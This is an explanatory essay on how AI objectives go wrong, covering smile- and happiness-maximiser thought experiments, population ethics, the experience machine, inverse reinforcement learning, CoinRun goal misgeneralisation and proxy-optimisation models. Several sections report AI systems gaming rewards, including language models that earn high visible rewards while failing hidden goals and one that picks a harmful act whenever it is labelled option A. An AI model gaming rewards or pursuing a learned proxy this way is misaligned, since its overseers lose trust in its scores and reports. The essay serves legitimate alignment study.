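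He illustrates a bad bias with an old story that he could never trace to a source. Army researchers trained a network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. It then classified another 100 photographs perfectly, but it did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks only on cloudy days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather rather than the tanks.

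People find it obvious that a molecular smiley face isn't a smile, but Yudkowsky thinks this judgment depends on knowing what the concept is for. Someone sorting artworks would say the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is only paint. He also argues that a flawless smile detector wouldn't save the proposal, since a machine that valued real human smiles could wire people's faces into permanent smiles and make copies. In 2004 Hibbard suggested that human expressions of agreement should correct the machine's idea of happiness. Yudkowsky replied that the machine might then mass-produce things resembling programmers who say "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms, which are easy to make.

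Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, objected that a machine able to control the galaxy could surely tell a picture from a face, and Loosemore regards all such scenarios as incoherent. Both objections, however, concern what a machine would do with its knowledge of what people meant. Hibbard had also listed signs of happiness other than smiles, and molecular smiley faces would lack signs such as voice, body language and a bank balance. A longer list would rule out the smiley faces, but a machine that values the signs would still have reason to produce them in people who weren't happy.

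### Jars and the dopamine drip

Other versions of the story leave out the signs and make happiness itself the machine's goal. Luke Muehlhauser's version appears in the *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. In it, a superintelligence programmed to maximise human happiness might find it easier to rewire people so that they are happiest "sitting quietly in jars" than to run a utopia that suits the brains we have now. The psychologist Gary Marcus brought the idea to a wider audience in a 2012 *New Yorker* article, which Loosemore quotes. Marcus wrote that an all-powerful computer programmed to maximise human pleasure "might consign us all to an intravenous dopamine drip".

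The machine chooses jars because they take less energy per person. Suppose, for example, that keeping one person at happiness 9 takes 100 units of energy in a good society, while keeping one person in a jar takes 1 unit. The society yields 0.09 of happiness per unit of energy. If the machine can create as many people as it likes and is maximising total happiness, it will choose jars even if each occupant's happiness is only 0.1. If it has a fixed number of people to look after and energy to spare, it will choose jars only if they make people happier than 9. The story usually assumes that they would, since a machine that can redesign brains could make people happier than an unaltered brain allows.

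Defining happiness more carefully changes the details of the outcome. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, consider several definitions. According to one account in neuroscience, pleasure is a "gloss" that certain brain regions add to sensations. A machine that maximised this gloss might apply it to everything people feel, or rebuild their brains to apply it to one convenient experience, such as lying motionless on the ground. If pleasure means any reward signal, in a brain or a computer, the machine might build trillions of tiny minds, each with its signal set to the highest number it can hold.

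A machine that aimed to satisfy people's desires, whether or not this pleased them, could produce a similar outcome. Human desires are often inconsistent, and one person's may conflict with another's, so rewriting them might be easier than satisfying them. The machine could make everyone want to lie on the ground, a desire that is easy to satisfy. A machine that aimed to minimise suffering could painlessly kill us all. Muehlhauser and Helm admit that they can't predict exactly what such machines would do, and each of these outcomes would require a machine with nearly unlimited power. But the examples suggest that replacing one definition of happiness with another, or with satisfied desire, isn't enough to produce anything like a good human life.

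### Five worlds

MIRI remarks that a demand such as "maximize human happiness" sounds simple because it contains few words. "Maximise happy humans" sounds simple for the same reason, but it could mean maximising average happiness, total happiness, or the number of people who count as happy. A programmer who wanted something easy to measure might count smiles. Suppose a machine can bring about any of the five worlds in this table, and that everyone within a world is equally happy.

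| World | People | Average happiness (0 to 10) | Total happiness | People at 4 or above | Smiles a detector could count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 billion | 9 | 90 billion | 10 billion | at most 10 billion |
| Q | 100 billion | 6 | 600 billion | 100 billion | at most 100 billion |
| R | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | at most 1 |
| T | 140 billion | 4 | 560 billion | 140 billion | at most 140 billion |
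| S | none | none | 0 | 0 | 1 trillion |

A maximiser of average happiness picks R, which contains only one person, who is contented. A maximiser of total happiness picks Q, and one that counts people at 4 or above picks T. The smile detector picks S, which contains a trillion smiling images and no people, even if everyone in the other worlds smiles all the time. None of them picks P, which is probably what most people who asked for happy humans would have meant.

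In familiar circumstances, these measures mostly agree. If the number of people is fixed, total happiness is the average multiplied by that number, so the two rank worlds in the same order. A health service that makes its patients happier raises both, and probably the number of smiles too. The average and the total can disagree only when the machine can change the number of people, by creating or eliminating them.

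The designer could get the machine to choose P by setting the threshold at 7, since only P and R have anyone above 6. But if the machine could also bring about a world of 20 billion people at happiness 7, it would prefer that to P, because happiness beyond the threshold doesn't add to the count. It would also have a reason to lower everyone's happiness to the threshold if that freed resources for more people.

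Maximising total happiness also depends on an unstated number. Someone has to choose the zero point on the scale, the level at which a life is neither good nor bad for the person living it, because adding a person raises the total only if her happiness is above that level. If zero is set at 5, everyone in T has a life worse than nothing and T's total falls to minus 140 billion, although Q still has the highest total. If it is set at 5.7, P has the highest total, with 33 billion to Q's 30 billion. Moving the zero point doesn't change which average is highest, because it shifts every average by the same amount.

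Philosophers who study population ethics, the question of how to compare worlds with different numbers of people, know these difficulties well. The most famous is what Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. If total happiness is all that counts, for any world of very happy people there is a better one with a vast number of people whose lives are barely worth living. Ten trillion people at 0.01 have a total of 100 billion, which is more than the total in P. Muehlhauser and Helm mention Parfit's work and Gustaf Arrhenius's in a single line about ways of combining value. Arrhenius has proved that no ranking of populations can meet every condition on a short list that most people would find hard to reject, so a designer can't assume that careful thought will produce a formula that satisfies her.

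Hibbard's mother would hardly choose R, since she would not give up her children for a world with one happy stranger. The obvious way to write down her concern for whichever child needs her most is to rank worlds by the happiness of their worst-off person, but that rule also ranks R first, because its worst-off person is at 10. To capture what she cares about, the objective would have to depend on which people already exist and what happens to them, which can't be worked out from just the number of people in each world and how happy they are.

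### What a perfect measure would fix

This objective has three separate faults. It uses a bad measure of happiness, doesn't settle how to add happiness up, and leaves out everything else. Suppose a perfect instrument could measure any being's happiness on a scale common to everyone, and nothing could fool it.

The instrument would fix the bad measure. It would register no happiness in a smiling image, so S would score zero. It would not count a face wired into a smile as happiness either. Yudkowsky mentions in passing a tiny agent with "a happiness counter set to a googolplex", and this agent would also score zero if it feels nothing. The instrument's common scale would also make it possible to add different people's happiness together.

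Measuring happiness more accurately would not settle how to add it up. The table already assumes perfect readings for P, Q, R and T, yet each of the three formulas ranks a different world first. A designer would still have to decide whether a hundred billion fairly happy people are preferable to ten billion very happy ones.

The objective would also still leave out everything except happiness. A world J could have the same ten billion people as P, each still at happiness 9, but sitting in jars instead of having friends, work and arguments and running their own affairs. Average happiness, total happiness and the number of people above a threshold would be the same in both worlds, as would any other quantity calculated only from how happy each person is. A machine maximising such a quantity would therefore rank P and J equally. If the jars raised everyone to 9.1, a machine maximising the average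 or the total would choose J.

In *Friendly superintelligent AI*, Prinzing supposes that philosophers have explained what happiness is and that programmers have turned the explanation into code. Even then, the machine could put electrodes in our brains and keep us in a permanent, empty euphoria. "We would feel happy," he writes, but he doesn't think of that as a life well lived.

A defender of Hibbard might object that nobody would call a person in a jar happy, because in everyday speech a happy person has people to love and things to do, and is not merely in a pleasant state. If the perfect instrument measured happiness in that sense, J would score badly. But the designers would then have to build into the instrument whatever makes a human life go well, including how much weight friendship should have against freedom or achievement. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* shows that weighing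 criteria is awkward even in shopping. Someone who listed 24 criteria for choosing a product would have to score each option on every criterion and decide how much each one counted, and it isn't clear that the scores should simply be added up.

Prinzing proposes instructing the machine to love humanity, as Hibbard wanted, but he understands love as caring about people's well-being for their own sake, and he counts autonomy as part of well-being. He concedes that this too works only if the machine has sensible views about what well-being is. A religious zealot, for example, might sincerely believe that forced conversion was good for people.

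### The experience machine

Whether J is really worse than P is a question about value, and the best-known test of it is a thought experiment from the philosopher Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experience you liked. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, believing that you were really writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick asked whether you would plug in for life. He expected most readers to refuse, and he concluded that something matters to us besides how our lives feel from the inside, since we want to do certain things and not just have the experience of doing them.

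Yudkowsky (2007), in *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, describes a smaller version of the test. The futurist Greg Stock told him that pills would soon simulate the joy of scientific discovery so well that real discovery couldn't match it. Yudkowsky answered that he would make sure never to take them. He still thinks the joy matters. In his view, a screensaver that makes beautiful pictures no one ever sees has no value, and a scientific discovery has its full value only if somebody really makes it and somebody enjoys it. He would also care whether people had shaped their own future or a hidden puppet master had arranged it, even if they could never tell.

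He also points out that to show that all value comes down to happiness, one would have to show that nothing else about an outcome ever counts. That is much harder than showing that happiness is always involved, or even that it counts most. It is easy to suppose that people are only after happiness because almost everything they value tends to make somebody happy.

If things other than happiness matter, there may be many of them. The philosopher William Frankena listed things people value for their own sake, including pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure. *Complexity of value*, an entry on the LessWrong wiki, argues that these don't seem to reduce to one another, even though people often pursue several together. It also notes that nobody can prove this without first settling deep questions about what morality is.

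Refusing to plug into Nozick's experience machine does not necessarily show that life inside would be worse. A person may refuse because she distrusts the machine, has children to look after, or is attached to the life she has. If she learned that she had spent the last forty years in the machine, the same attachment might lead her to stay.

Unlike Nozick's customers, no one asked the people in the jars for their consent. Much of the story's horror may come from the force involved, so a fair test should suppose that everyone had volunteered. Their experiences are also far duller. Nozick offers a lifetime of seeming to write novels and make friends, while Marcus's drip supplies a single sensation, so somebody could accept the tank and still refuse the drip. If she refused because endless sameness wouldn't really be pleasant, she would be objecting to how the machine measured pleasure. She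 would be denying that pleasure is everything only if she granted that the drip felt better, minute by minute, than any other life, and still refused it.

### The hedonist's reply

A hedonist, in the philosophical sense, thinks that only pleasure is good in itself and only suffering is bad in itself. Hedonistic utilitarians add that we should maximise pleasure minus suffering. Muehlhauser and Helm note that the theory still has defenders, including the Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö. They argue that our dislike of worlds full of artificial pleasure suggests that pleasure isn't all we value. A hedonist can accept that we value other things but deny that this shows those things are good in themselves.

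She can also explain the dislike away. People who lost touch with reality or gave up control of their affairs have usually suffered for it. We learned to value truth and freedom because they normally lead to happiness, or at least prevent misery, and we go on valuing them when we imagine a case in which they don't. On this account, our feelings about the jars are themselves a kind of proxy, formed in familiar circumstances, and we have no reason to trust them in such strange ones. If a universe of engineered bliss really contains more happiness than any other, it is better, and our discomfort is no objection.

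Some people want engineered happiness. In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, Pearce looks forward to a future in which people edit their own genes, phase out the biology of suffering and enjoy "gradients of lifelong bliss". "Gradients" means that their happiness would still rise and fall, so they could go on preferring some things to others and acting on those preferences. This future is very different from the jars, and one could welcome it without being a hedonist.

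An explanation like the hedonist's would also undermine her own view. Evolution gave us pleasure because it tended to lead our ancestors to food and mates. If we have reason to distrust our attachment to freedom because it arose from being useful, we have the same reason to distrust our attachment to pleasure. She may answer that we know pleasure is good just by feeling it, which we can't do with freedom. Philosophers disagree about whether that answer succeeds, and no experiment on a machine could settle the matter.

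Even a committed hedonist could object to a happy-human maximiser. A universe of smiling images contains no pleasure, so she would call it a total waste. If she cares about total happiness, she would regard R as almost as bad. She would also object to the word "human", because if tiny digital minds could feel more pleasure from the same energy, a machine that kept making people would be wasting energy. She would count only the jars and the drip as a success, and only if they held as much pleasure as anything else the machine could make.

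The scenarios therefore require different assumptions about what is good. To condemn the smiling faces, we need only think that a world with someone in it can be better than a world of pictures. R and T require a view about how many people there should be and how happy they should be. Condemning the jars requires claiming that a pleasant life can lack something important, which hedonists reject. Condemning the paperclips also requires a premise about value, because Yudkowsky is right that facts alone don't make a flourishing civilisation better than a heap of wire, but hardly anyone would dispute that premise.

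A designer can still give a machine an objective that is wrong by her own standards. If she would never endorse a world of people in jars, an objective that ranks that world first is not the one she intended, even if hedonists are right about value. She needs an argument against hedonism to conclude that the outcome would also be bad, and not just unwelcome to her.

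## Underspecified, misspecified and mislearned objectives

A machine that puts everyone in jars could have acquired its objective in several ways. Its designers may have asked for happy people without deciding what they meant by that, or written a formula without foreseeing its consequences. Or they may have written a formula they would still defend, but trained a system that pursues something else. Rewriting the formula would help only if the formula was wrong.

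An objective is *underspecified* if the designers' words, examples and rewards don't fully determine it. That is, two rankings of outcomes can fit all of these and still differ on which of two outcomes is better.

A *misspecified* objective is definite but ranks outcomes differently from how its designers would. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call a reward misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the true order of preference. This definition is strict, because swapping two mediocre outcomes would break the order without changing what a maximiser does. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, use a more practical test. They ask whether any policy (a rule for choosing actions) that scores highest on the specified objective would be unacceptable to the people who set it.

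A *mislearned* objective is one that a system acquires in training and that differs from the specified one. Researchers can test for it by putting the trained system in a new situation and scoring its behaviour by the specified objective. According to *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), a system with a mislearned objective acts skilfully but scores badly, whereas a system exploiting a misspecified objective scores well but does something its designers didn't want. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) reports the second pattern in language models playing text versions of simple safety games. The models earned high visible rewards but did poorly on a hidden measure of what the designers wanted, and further training on the visible reward widened the gap.

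| Case | Failure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Make as many paperclips as you can" | Underspecified | The owner's words fit rankings with and without a limit |
| Bostrom's factory AI | Misspecified | The goal is definite, and its designers would reject the best outcome |
| Squiggle maximiser | Mislearned | The makers specified some other goal |
| "Maximise happy humans" | Underspecified | The phrase fits average happiness, total happiness and a headcount |
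| Total happiness, for a designer who values autonomy | Misspecified | The formula can rank a world of jars first |
| Network trained to recognise smiles | Mislearned | It accepts molecular smiley faces, which its trainers did not mean |
| Machine that takes its values from that network | Misspecified | Its makers gave it a definite but wrong objective |

The smile detector shows how one failure can lead to another. The training pictures did not fully specify the concept, the network learned the wrong one, and the engineers then made that wrong concept another machine's goal. The second machine might learn its goal perfectly and still fill the galaxy with smiley faces.

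### Reward functions that fit the same choices

Suppose the designer of the four-world table has said only that she prefers the flourishing world (B) to today's world (A). Ignoring ties, there are 24 ways to rank the four worlds, and 12 of them put B above A. Six of those 12 put B first and the other six put C or D first, so her statement still leaves three candidates for the best world.

Watching someone choose is no more decisive. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe an assistant that learns to book flights from a customer called Alice. It scores each flight by its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night, with a weight on each feature. Alice's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she likes cheap, direct, daytime flights. The assistant sees her choose twice:

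| | Flight she chose | Flights she rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | Cost 7, direct, night | Cost 4, one stop, night; cost 8, one stop, day |
| Second choice | Cost 8, direct, night | Cost 5, one stop, night; cost 7, one stop, day |

The weights 1, −5 and 2 predict both choices equally well, because a strong dislike of stops is enough to explain them. But these weights also imply that Alice enjoys paying more and flying at night. She would score a direct daytime flight at cost 4 as −4 and a direct night flight at cost 9 as −12. The assistant would score them 4 and 11, so it would book the night flight, even though she prefers the daytime one.

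Weights of 0, 0 and 0 also fit her choices. They make all flights equally good, so whatever she picks is optimal. The same problem arises throughout *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from behaviour by assuming that the behaviour maximises reward. If every step of an endless process gives the same reward c, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the total is c/(1 − γ) under every policy, so any behaviour is optimal. A researcher can exclude constant rewards by assumption, but many other reward functions still fit the behaviour.

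### Harmless and harmful ambiguity

Langosco and colleagues describe a distinction that Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh drew in 2016. Some reward functions differ only in how they represent the same preferences. Others would make different behaviour optimal in some situations, but the observer hasn't seen any of those situations.

As with utilities, multiplying every reward by a positive number doesn't change which policy is best. Neither does *potential shaping*, though this is less obvious. Potential shaping assigns each state s any number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over an endless run with bounded potentials, the potential added at each step cancels with the one subtracted at the next, leaving only −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy's total from that start therefore changes by the same amount.

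Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and a doorway has a potential of 100, while its surroundings have 0. The agent gets a bonus of 90 for entering the doorway and a penalty of 100 for leaving it. Discounted by one step, the penalty is worth 90, which cancels the bonus. Someone watching an agent with γ = 0.9 couldn't tell whether its reward function included this bonus and penalty.

The difference matters if someone gives the inferred rewards to a system with a different discount factor. At γ = 0.5, the penalty is worth only 50 on entry, so passing through the doorway gains 40. A potential of 100,000 would make the gain 40,000, enough to outweigh everything else the reward function measures. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves a general version of this result. In all but trivial environments, two reward functions that explain the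 same behaviour under one discount factor can be as far apart under another as the paper's measure of distance allows.

Changing how actions affect the world causes similar trouble. Suppose one reward function rewards an agent for pressing a button marked "right" and another rewards it for moving right. Both give the same rewards as long as the button works. If someone swaps the wiring of the left and right buttons, the best policy for one becomes the worst for the other. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes that its framework cannot guarantee that an inferred reward will carry over to arbitrary new dynamics or discounting, although carrying it over to new starting positions is safe.

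Restricting the reward functions under consideration helps only partly. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) finds that when rewards can depend on fewer features of each step, most environments allow fewer kinds of potential shaping, but still some.

Likewise, the zero point on the happiness scale affects what a maximiser of total happiness does only once it can change the number of people. So whether an ambiguity is harmless depends on which environments the system will act in and what it will be able to do there.

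### The CoinRun experiment

Langosco and colleagues produced a mislearned objective in a simple video game, as they reported in a 2022 conference paper. In the game, CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. The researchers trained a neural network on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps. It earned a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. The coin was always at the right-hand end, beside a wall, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward.

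They then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward function wasn't misspecified, because it would have given a reward of 10 for the coin wherever it was. But nothing in the training levels taught the agent to favour the coin over the right-hand end.

"Go right" was only a guess about what the agent had learned, since it might instead have learned to head for the end wall. The researchers tested this by letting it walk through the wall. In all 114 cases where it reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. A second part of the system, which estimated future reward to guide the training, had learned a different proxy. Its estimates were highest at the wall, and showing it a coin made no discernible difference to them. Anyone who diagnoses a mislearned objective from behaviour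 faces the same ambiguity as in inverse reinforcement learning, and has to devise situations in which the possible objectives would lead to different behaviour.

In another test, the researchers trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. This counts as a mistake only if the designers cared more about lines than yellow things, and nothing in the training indicated that they did.

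Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But someone had to realise that the coin's position mattered, and Shah and colleagues warn that designers may not think of every feature that needs varying.

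### Later experiments

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) used the game *CoinRun* to test a system that left its objective undecided until a person chose it. For comparison, an ordinary agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 test levels. A crude rule that always moved right, sometimes jumping, managed 55.50 per cent, so the ordinary agent probably got most of its coins by accident. Their system examined 50 new levels without receiving any reward and formed two hypotheses about what the original reward had been for. A person chose the right one from a picture illustrating each. After more training on that hypothesis, the agent got the coin 71.70 per cent of the time. A version that pursued the average of both hypotheses, without human input, reached 65.42 per cent.

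One bit of human advice helped a good deal, but only because the system had already narrowed the possibilities to two, one of which was right. The researchers tested their proprietary algorithm on a single game, and its best agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a few training levels that distinguish a proxy from the true goal may not be enough to prevent an agent from learning the proxy. They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy there is also best for the true goal. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and 99 per cent of training levels are non-distinguishing. An agent that pursues only the proxy loses at most 0.01 from its average score, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average could still produce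 that agent. In two of their three small maze games, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until about 10 per cent of levels distinguished the proxy from the true goal. In the third, about 1 per cent was enough.

Their remedy is to train on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable score. If the agent ignores the true goal, these will include levels where doing so lowers its score. They prove that an agent trained nearly perfectly in this way will do nearly as well as possible on any mixture of the available levels. In practice the method usually helped, but it did worse than ordinary training in one game when the program's estimate of the best achievable score was wrong. It also requires designers to be able to produce situations that expose a wrong goal, such as a world of people in jars for a happiness machine, and to reward them correctly.

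The goal an agent learns is partly predictable. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to seek coloured shapes in mazes, some with one goal and some with two in succession. They then had each agent choose between objects in 276 different pairs. A simple scoring of the objects predicted which object an agent would choose more often in about 90 per cent of the pairs held back for testing. Agents tended to choose objects that shared features with their training goals, and shape usually mattered more than colour. Goals from the first stage of training often survived the second. These are toy agents, but their mislearned goals were far less arbitrary than molecular squiggles.

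Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) built a version of CoinRun for language models in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They trained models on 1,266 multiple-choice maths questions whose correct answer was always option A, then tested them on questions with shuffled answers. The accuracy of Meta's Llama 3.1-8B fell from 82 to 31 per cent, and it chose A 94 per cent of the time. Larger models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family mostly avoided the shortcut.

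Some models worked out the right number and then chose A anyway. A smaller Qwen2.5 model did this on about 66 per cent of questions according to another language model that judged its reasoning, or 19 per cent by a stricter numerical check. The preference for A also extended beyond maths. Given a choice between a harmful act and honest work, the most susceptible model followed the letter rather than the content, picking the harmful act in 84 per cent of samples when it was option A and never when it was option B. More training with shuffled answers removed the preference in some models but left others choosing A too often.

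### The Objective Satisfaction Assumption

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that people in machine learning often speak as though training a system on an objective produces a system that satisfies it. They call this the *Objective Satisfaction Assumption*. Under this assumption, the trained system has the lowest average loss, or penalty, of any possible system over all the situations it will actually meet.

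They divide its shortfall into three parts. *Approximation error* arises because a network of limited size can't represent every possible system. *Estimation error* arises because designers train on a sample of situations that may differ from the ones the system will meet. *Optimisation error* arises because training stops before finding the network that fits the sample best. Suppose the best possible system errs in 2 per cent of cases, the best network of the chosen size in 3 per cent, the network that best fits the training sample in 8 per cent, and the trained network in 9 per cent. The approximation error is then 1 percentage point, the estimation error 5 and the optimisation error 1. In CoinRun, the failure came mainly from estimation error, since the sample contained no levels with the coin anywhere else.

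Maier and colleagues add misspecification as a separate gap, because L is only a proxy for what the developers want. They argue that every realistic system has both gaps, and that under strong enough optimisation, optimising the proxy further may work against the true goal. Nobody can tell in advance when this will start, so they call for a principled limit on how hard developers optimise general-purpose AI.

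The assumption is certainly false as they define it, but the definition is so strict that one avoidable mistake refutes it. A classifier that mislabels a few blurry photos of cats has not acquired a competing goal. To infer a dangerous objective from errors, one has to show that the errors are large and consistently in one direction, as they were in CoinRun.

The optimisation error in the decomposition can also be negative, because stopping training early sometimes produces a network that does better on new cases than the one that fits the sample best. This supports their suggestion of stopping early but weakens their proof, which treats all three errors as never negative so that any one of them would refute the assumption. On their call for a limit, not knowing where optimisation becomes harmful doesn't show that it usually will. They expect harm because the gap between proxy and goal can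 grow along any of the many dimensions the proxy leaves unconstrained.

### Tracing a failure to its source

Sienicki and Sienicki hold that investigators need to trace a system's failure to specification, learning, execution or some interaction between them, rather than always blaming the objective. Investigators can't conclude from a high score that a system did the intended task, or from a surprising action that it has acquired a different goal.

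Shah and colleagues describe an agent that failed in two of these ways. Its developers rewarded it for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, and it learned to follow a partner that knew the order. When Shah and colleagues turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, a failure of execution because it no longer did anything competent. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed skilfully and kept incurring penalties, although it could observe them. The reward was correct and the agent's skills were intact, so this was a failure of learning.

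Real systems can be harder to diagnose. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but which gave detailed advice on robbing a grocery store. If its training included few harmful requests, it may have learned to be informative whatever the question, in which case the objective was mislearned. But OpenAI had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness first during training. If the raters preferred harmful answers, the model learned what they rewarded, and the objective was misspecified. Investigators would need to see the ratings, not just the model's answer, to tell which happened.

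When the specification is wrong, where the error lies matters more than its size. Sienicki and Sienicki prove that if the specified score is within ε of the designers' own score for every available policy, then a perfect maximiser of the specified score chooses a policy that the designers would score at most 2ε below the best one available. On a scale of 100 with ε = 1, the specified score could overrate the chosen policy by one point and underrate the best policy by one point, so the gap is at most two points. This guarantee is measured by the designers' score, which might itself leave out something critical. It also requires the two scores to be close for every policy the system could choose, but designers can usually check only the policies they have seen.

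## What happens to values the objective leaves out

In the comment where he compared AI systems to genies, Stuart Russell also argued that a system optimising a function of many variables will often push those its objective leaves out to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, they may find the result very bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a model to show when this happens and how bad the result can be.

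### The model

A world-state in the model is a list of L numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L), one for each attribute that people care about. True utility, U(s), represents the intended objective and rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same. Each attribute has a minimum value that it cannot fall below.

People can't have unlimited amounts of everything, so the model includes a cost function C, and a world s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0. Cost rises with every attribute, so they all compete for one budget. The designers give the system a proxy that depends on only J of the attributes and rises with each of those. Starting from some initial world, the system makes gradual changes within the budget until the proxy is as high as possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing about the route it takes.

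Their first theorem is that if the system settles on a final world, every unmentioned attribute is at its minimum there. To see why, suppose one unmentioned attribute were still above its minimum. Lowering it slightly would free some of the budget without changing the proxy, and using that budget to increase a mentioned attribute would raise the proxy. The system would therefore not have settled on that world.

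The proof works only if every attribute uses resources. If an unmentioned attribute used none, lowering it would free no resources, and the system would have no reason to lower it. The theorem also doesn't show that the final world is bad, because people might gain more from the mentioned attributes than they lose from the others.

### A worked example

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of these four attributes, whose squares can sum to at most 100. Because of the squaring, each further unit of an attribute uses up more of the 100. Raising an attribute from 1 to 2 uses 3, while raising it from 7 to 8 uses 15. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely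 hard, so the proxy counts only revenue and engagement.

The paper gives no starting values, so suppose each attribute has a minimum of 0 and the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with plenty of diversity and well-being. Suppose also that the system raises the first two attributes equally, lowers the last two equally and always uses the whole budget.

| World | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
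| (3, 3, 6.4, 6.4) | 6 | 18.8 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (6, 6, 3.7, 3.7) | 12 | 19.5 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the proxy works well, because revenue starts so low that a small increase reduces diversity by only about a seventh as much. At (5, 5, 5, 5) the gain and the loss are equal, and at (7, 7, 1, 1) each further unit of revenue reduces diversity by about seven units. The last step in the table raises the proxy by 1 per cent and lowers true utility by almost 2 per cent. The proxy score doesn't show where true utility stops rising with it, so designers who stopped testing at a score of 10 would have seen only improvement.

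The starting point matters too. The same final world would be a great improvement on (1, 1, 1, 1), where utility is 4, but every step from (5, 5, 5, 5) would do harm.

### When the loss has no limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives the condition under which optimisation can push utility as low as you like. For every level of utility u, the set of worlds that fit the budget and have utility of at least u, ignoring the minimums for now, must be *compact*. Here that means the set includes its own boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity, so anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction eventually either breaks the budget or falls below u. By the theorem, this condition holds exactly when, for every incomplete proxy, every u and every unmentioned attribute, a low enough minimum for that attribute guarantees that optimisation will push utility down to u or lower.

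The argument resembles the first proof. If the set of worlds with utility of at least u is compact, one of them has the highest proxy score. From that world, the system can slightly lower an unmentioned attribute, if that attribute is above its minimum, and use the freed resources to raise a mentioned one. The new world has a higher proxy score than any in the set, so a system that keeps raising its score must end up in a world with utility below u.

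The recommendation example never gets that bad, even if the minimums are far below 0. The system would stop lowering diversity at 0, because going to −1 would use up budget instead of freeing it (the square of −1 is 1). The theorem assumes that cost always rises with each attribute, and a sum of squares does so only above 0.

With a different utility function, the loss has no limit. Suppose true utility is the sum of the natural logarithms of the four attributes. It starts at 3.9, rises to 6.4 at (5, 5, 5, 5) and is back to 3.9 at (7, 7, 1, 1). When diversity and well-being have each fallen to 0.001, utility is −9.9, and each further tenfold cut in both subtracts another 4.6. Under this function, no amount of the other attributes can offset the complete loss of one. But if no attribute could fall below 1, the system would have to stop at (7, 7, 1, 1), where utility is the same as at the start.

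Whether a loss is unlimited also depends on the utility scale. Multiplying the four attributes ranks worlds in the same order as adding their logarithms, as long as all four are above 0. But the product can only fall from 49 at the start to 0, while the sum of logarithms can fall without limit. Only choices between gambles can show which scale is right, as with the designer's gap between today's world and the flourishing one. Someone with the logarithmic utility would refuse every gamble with any chance of losing all diversity, whereas someone with the product utility would accept some of them.

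### When omission costs nothing

Now suppose that the attributes themselves, rather than their squares, may sum to at most 16, and that people value all four equally. The system again starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), where utility is 16. It ends at (8, 8, 0, 0), where utility is still 16. It has driven diversity and well-being to their minimums, as the first theorem says, but people gained as much from the other two attributes as they lost from these.

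The same change would lower utility from 30 to 16 if people valued diversity and well-being twice as much as the other two attributes, but raise it from 18 to 32 if they valued revenue and engagement twice as much. The proxy leaves out the same two attributes in both cases, so omission alone can't explain the harm. The harm depends on how the rate at which the budget lets the system exchange one attribute for another compares with the rate people would accept.

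Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell express this through an attribute's *sensitivity*, the utility gained from a small increase divided by the amount of budget the increase uses. In the example with squares, the sensitivity of an attribute at level s is 1/(2s), so it starts at 1/2 for revenue and 1/14 for diversity. Moving budget from diversity to revenue therefore raises utility until their sensitivities are equal at (5, 5, 5, 5). A proxy is likely to become harmful when sensitivity falls as an attribute grows, either because people care less about each further unit or because each further unit uses more of the budget. If sensitivity never changes, an exchange that raises utility at first will continue to raise it.

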